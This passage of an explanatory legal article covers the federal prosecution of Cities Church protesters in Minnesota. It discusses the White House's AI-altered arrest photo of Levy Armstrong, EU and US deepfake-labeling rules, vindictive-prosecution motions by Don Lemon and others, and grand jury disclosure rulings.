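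Congress is in a much better position to restrict these posts, because the government has no free speech rights against it. A rule for federal agencies would be the easiest to defend in court. If Congress tried to control what the president himself posts, he could object that it was interfering with his office.

In December 2025, the month before the arrest, Representatives Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, and Pete Sessions, a Republican from Texas, introduced the Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act, which would require disclaimers on AI-generated content that federal officials publish. It has not become law. The government could also avoid a rule limited to AI by having someone add the tears manually.

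### The European rule on satire

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires a person or organization that uses AI to make a *deep fake* to disclose that the content is artificial. The law defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered material that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. (Lawmakers gave companies whose generators were already on the market until December to meet a separate duty, to put machine-readable marks in their output.)

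The law is less strict about art and jokes. The maker of a deepfake that is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work" must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as in a film's credits.

The White House would have the most trouble with the word "evidently." To get the lighter treatment, it would have to show that viewers could see the satire for themselves, so a later post about memes wouldn't help. Even if it succeeded, it would still have to give viewers some notice. The cartoon of the weeping detainee would need no disclosure, because nobody would mistake it for an authentic photograph.

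The comparison with Article 50 is hypothetical because the White House posted the arrest photo more than six months before the duty took effect, and a European regulator would have little chance of enforcing a fine against another country's government. Like the American bill, Article 50 does not cover pictures altered without AI.

### The arrest photo in court

The altered photo has been more useful in the criminal case than in any claim over the picture itself. Defense attorney Jeffrey Lichtman thought it might prejudice people against Levy Armstrong, but he also told The Intercept that in her defense, "I'd try to use it as evidence that this was a political prosecution." He reasoned that the White House, which had posted the photo, also controlled Bondi.

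Within two weeks, her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, asked the court to lift her release conditions because co-defendants released on 30 January had no such restrictions. According to Mediaite's *Judges Deny DOJ’s Motions to Keep MN Church Protesters Locked Up*, she and Chauntyll Allen needed approval to travel outside Minnesota, couldn't possess firearms or contact witnesses, and had to stay away from the church.

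Most of Kushner's four-page filing was about her circumstances. She had lived in Minnesota for 23 years, had a family and two businesses there, and often traveled for work and activism. Kushner also objected that the ban on guns in her home infringed her husband's rights. He cited the picture as evidence of the government's "nakedly obvious bad faith." He wrote that the White House had darkened her face and altered the picture to make it "falsely appear that she was crying," and he accused the Justice Department of using her mugshot as a "trophy."

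Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake*, which quotes the filing at length, dates it to the weekend of 31 January. The New Republic's *White House’s AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court* dates it to the following Monday. In the words Raw Story quotes, Kushner said only that it was "possible" such incidents had already influenced the court's treatment of the co-defendants. The New Republic reports him as claiming that they had, but no judge had said so.

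*United States v. Levy-Armstrong et al*, a list of the main filings kept by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, also includes no ruling on Levy Armstrong's request. William Kelly, one of the two people arrested with her, got some of his conditions changed in March, and the court overruled the government's appeal in April.

### From three defendants to 38

The prosecution grew even though judges were skeptical at first. Magistrate Judge Micko, who crossed out the FACE Act charge against Levy Armstrong, had refused to approve arrest warrants for Don Lemon and four others, CBS News reported. Prosecutors asked the chief district judge for a quick review of that decision, then went to a federal appeals court, which declined to intervene.

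Prosecutors then went to a grand jury, a group of citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence in secret and decide whether it justifies a charge. On 29 January it indicted nine people, including Levy Armstrong, Lemon and the reporter Georgia Fort. A second indictment on 26 February raised the total to 39. It charged all of them under both the conspiracy law and the FACE Act, which revived the charge Micko had rejected. In March prosecutors dropped the case against Heather Lewis, leaving 38 defendants.

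St. Paul's city attorney, Irene Kao, announced in June that the protesters would not face state charges, according to Biblical Recorder's *City attorney refuses to prosecute Cities Church protesters* (2026).

In May a judge ordered prosecutors to hand over unredacted material, according to the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *Judge Orders Unredacted Discovery in Cities Church Protest Case* (2026). A defense lawyer accused the government of removing witnesses from its reports because it feared they would describe a peaceful protest.

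### Don Lemon's motion

On 7 August Lemon asked the court to dismiss the charges as a *vindictive prosecution*, one brought to punish someone for exercising a legal right. A defendant can win by giving objective evidence of that motive, or by showing circumstances so suspicious that the court presumes it. Judges normally assume that prosecutors act properly, so both are hard to do.

*Don Lemon's Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution* cites the White House's "When life gives you lemons…" post on its first page and argues that the White House "made a mockery" of his arrest. The post is vivid evidence of hostility but weak evidence about the decision to charge him, because it appeared the day after the indictment and the White House staff who wrote it weren't responsible for that decision. The altered picture of Levy Armstrong is similarly weak evidence because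 it appeared two days after prosecutors filed their first complaint against her.

Lemon's better evidence comes from officials who ran the prosecution. Within hours of the protest, Harmeet Dhillon, then head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, told him on X that the First Amendment didn't protect his "pseudo journalism" and added, "You are on notice!" Bondi said her department was "coming after you" and that she didn't care "if you're a failed CNN journalist."

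The motion also alleges that Gerber, the ICE agent whose affidavit supported the first arrests, falsely swore that Lemon had chanted with the protesters. Fort's lawyers, Walker, Ebert and colleagues (2026), write in *Georgia Ellyse Fort's Motion to Dismiss Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution* that Gerber swore in at least fifteen warrant applications that Fort had chanted, and that the government later admitted she hadn't. Neither motion shows that he misquoted Levy Armstrong's livestream, but his unsupported descriptions deserve more caution.

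One episode in Lemon's motion rests on a judge's decision. Magistrate Judge Docherty refused a warrant for information about subscribers to Lemon's YouTube channel because he found no probable cause. The motion alleges that agents then demanded the information with a customs summons, which is meant to enforce import duties and customs law. According to the motion, the government defended the summonses by saying that the case involved "an attempted assault on a federal officer."

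Vindictive prosecution claims rarely succeed, but one did in May 2026. A federal judge in Tennessee threw out the criminal case against Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran man whom the administration had wrongly deported and who had fought his deportation in court (Techdirt's *Judge Dismisses Charges Against Kilmar Abrego Garcia* (2026)). Lemon's lawyers cite the ruling, though it doesn't bind the court in Minnesota.

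### What the government replies

Prosecutors deny that they charged anyone for journalism or political views. The *Government's Consolidated Opposition to Defense Motions for Disclosure of Grand Jury Transcripts*, filed in March, begins "Journalists are not above the law" and accuses Lemon, Fort and a third defendant of taking part in "attacking a church during Sunday worship services." In May, the government's *Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Disclose Grand Jury Proceedings* called a request from 33 other defendants a "premature effort to litigate the merits." The government opposed the vindictive prosecution motions on 16 October.

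The church's lawyers take the same side. In The Daily Signal's *Why Don Lemon’s 3 Legal Maneuvers Are Doomed to Fail*, Renee Carlson, general counsel of the firm that represents Cities Church, said that Lemon was using the First Amendment "to defend his participation in the invasion of a church." Another lawyer, Hammer, argued that the First Amendment has never justified trespass and that a reporter can ask permission to enter. Those are good arguments against a general right of reporters to enter a church, but trespass is not one of the federal charges, which require proof of things such as force, threats or obstruction.

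### The grand jury records

The defendants asked to see what prosecutors had told the grand jury. They argued that officials, including the president, had misstated the law in public, so prosecutors might have misled the jurors in private. Micko denied the request on 10 June, writing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) that public statements by high officials don't show that the lawyers in the grand jury room did anything improper. He added that prosecutors don't have to instruct grand jurors on the law or show them evidence that favors the accused.

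Micko's first reason was that hostility from the president's staff, however open, doesn't prove misconduct by the prosecutors handling the case. That reasoning would be a problem for anyone relying on a White House picture. But Micko was deciding only whether to open secret records. He noted that the defendants weren't asking him to dismiss the case for outrageous government conduct, which is a separate claim. They made that claim in a joint motion on 31 August.

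By then Judge Laura Provinzino had taken up their objections to Micko's decision. On 18 August, in the *Order for In Camera Review* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), she ordered the government to give her transcripts of both grand jury presentations within a week, including the legal instructions, the testimony and the answers to jurors' questions. She wrote that she needed to review the material *in camera*, meaning privately, to rule on the objections.

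The News International's *Don Lemon case faces new scrutiny* (2026) pointed out that Provinzino had not found any misconduct, although some headlines made the order sound like a defeat for the government. The order was still unusual. Mark Wolf, a former federal judge, said there is "a high bar to getting grand jury materials."

### The November hearings

More than five dozen motions were pending when the court scheduled four hearings for early November. On the first day, 3 November, Levy Armstrong told reporters outside that the charges were "a clear targeted attack," according to MPR News. Combs (2026) reported in *Cities Church defendants say FACE Act charges are political* that defense lawyers argued the prosecution was political and prosecutors disagreed.

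In another motion, which doesn't depend on anyone's motive, the defense argues that the protesters' conduct would not be a crime under the charged laws even if everything in the indictment were true. The indictment treats the group's presence in the church and chants such as "ICE out of Minnesota" as intimidation. The defense says the law requires physical force, a threat of violence or a full blockade of the exits. Parishioners' accounts of blocked stairs and a crowded sanctuary could matter a great deal, but at this stage the judge considers mainly what the indictment alleges.

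A recent decision in New Jersey favors the defense reading. Judge Katharine Hayden dismissed the Justice Department's civil FACE Act suit over a violent 2024 protest outside a synagogue. She held that the law doesn't "impose liability for disruptive, offensive, or hostile advocacy as such" (Higgins, 2026, *US judge tosses Trump lawsuit targeting pro-Palestinian protesters in NJ*), but gave the government 30 days to file a new version. Her decision doesn't bind Provinzino. The Minnesota protesters' case is also harder to defend because they went inside during a service.

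On 10 November, the day of the last scheduled hearing, Levy Armstrong's lawyers filed a page of the grand jury testimony about her words. The indictment alleges that she told the pastor, "The time for judgment has come," and presents this as a threat. But Parnell had testified that she said "judgment begins in the House of God," which he recognized as a quotation from the First Letter of Peter. Burris reports in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations* that Levy Armstrong denies saying it and that the defense hasn't found it on any recording. Her lawyers accepted that the judge can't decide at this stage whether she said it.

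NACDL's list, which runs to 16 October, contains no ruling on any of the motions to dismiss, and the news reports of the November hearings don't mention one. No judge in the case is known to have ruled on whether the altered photo shows bad faith.
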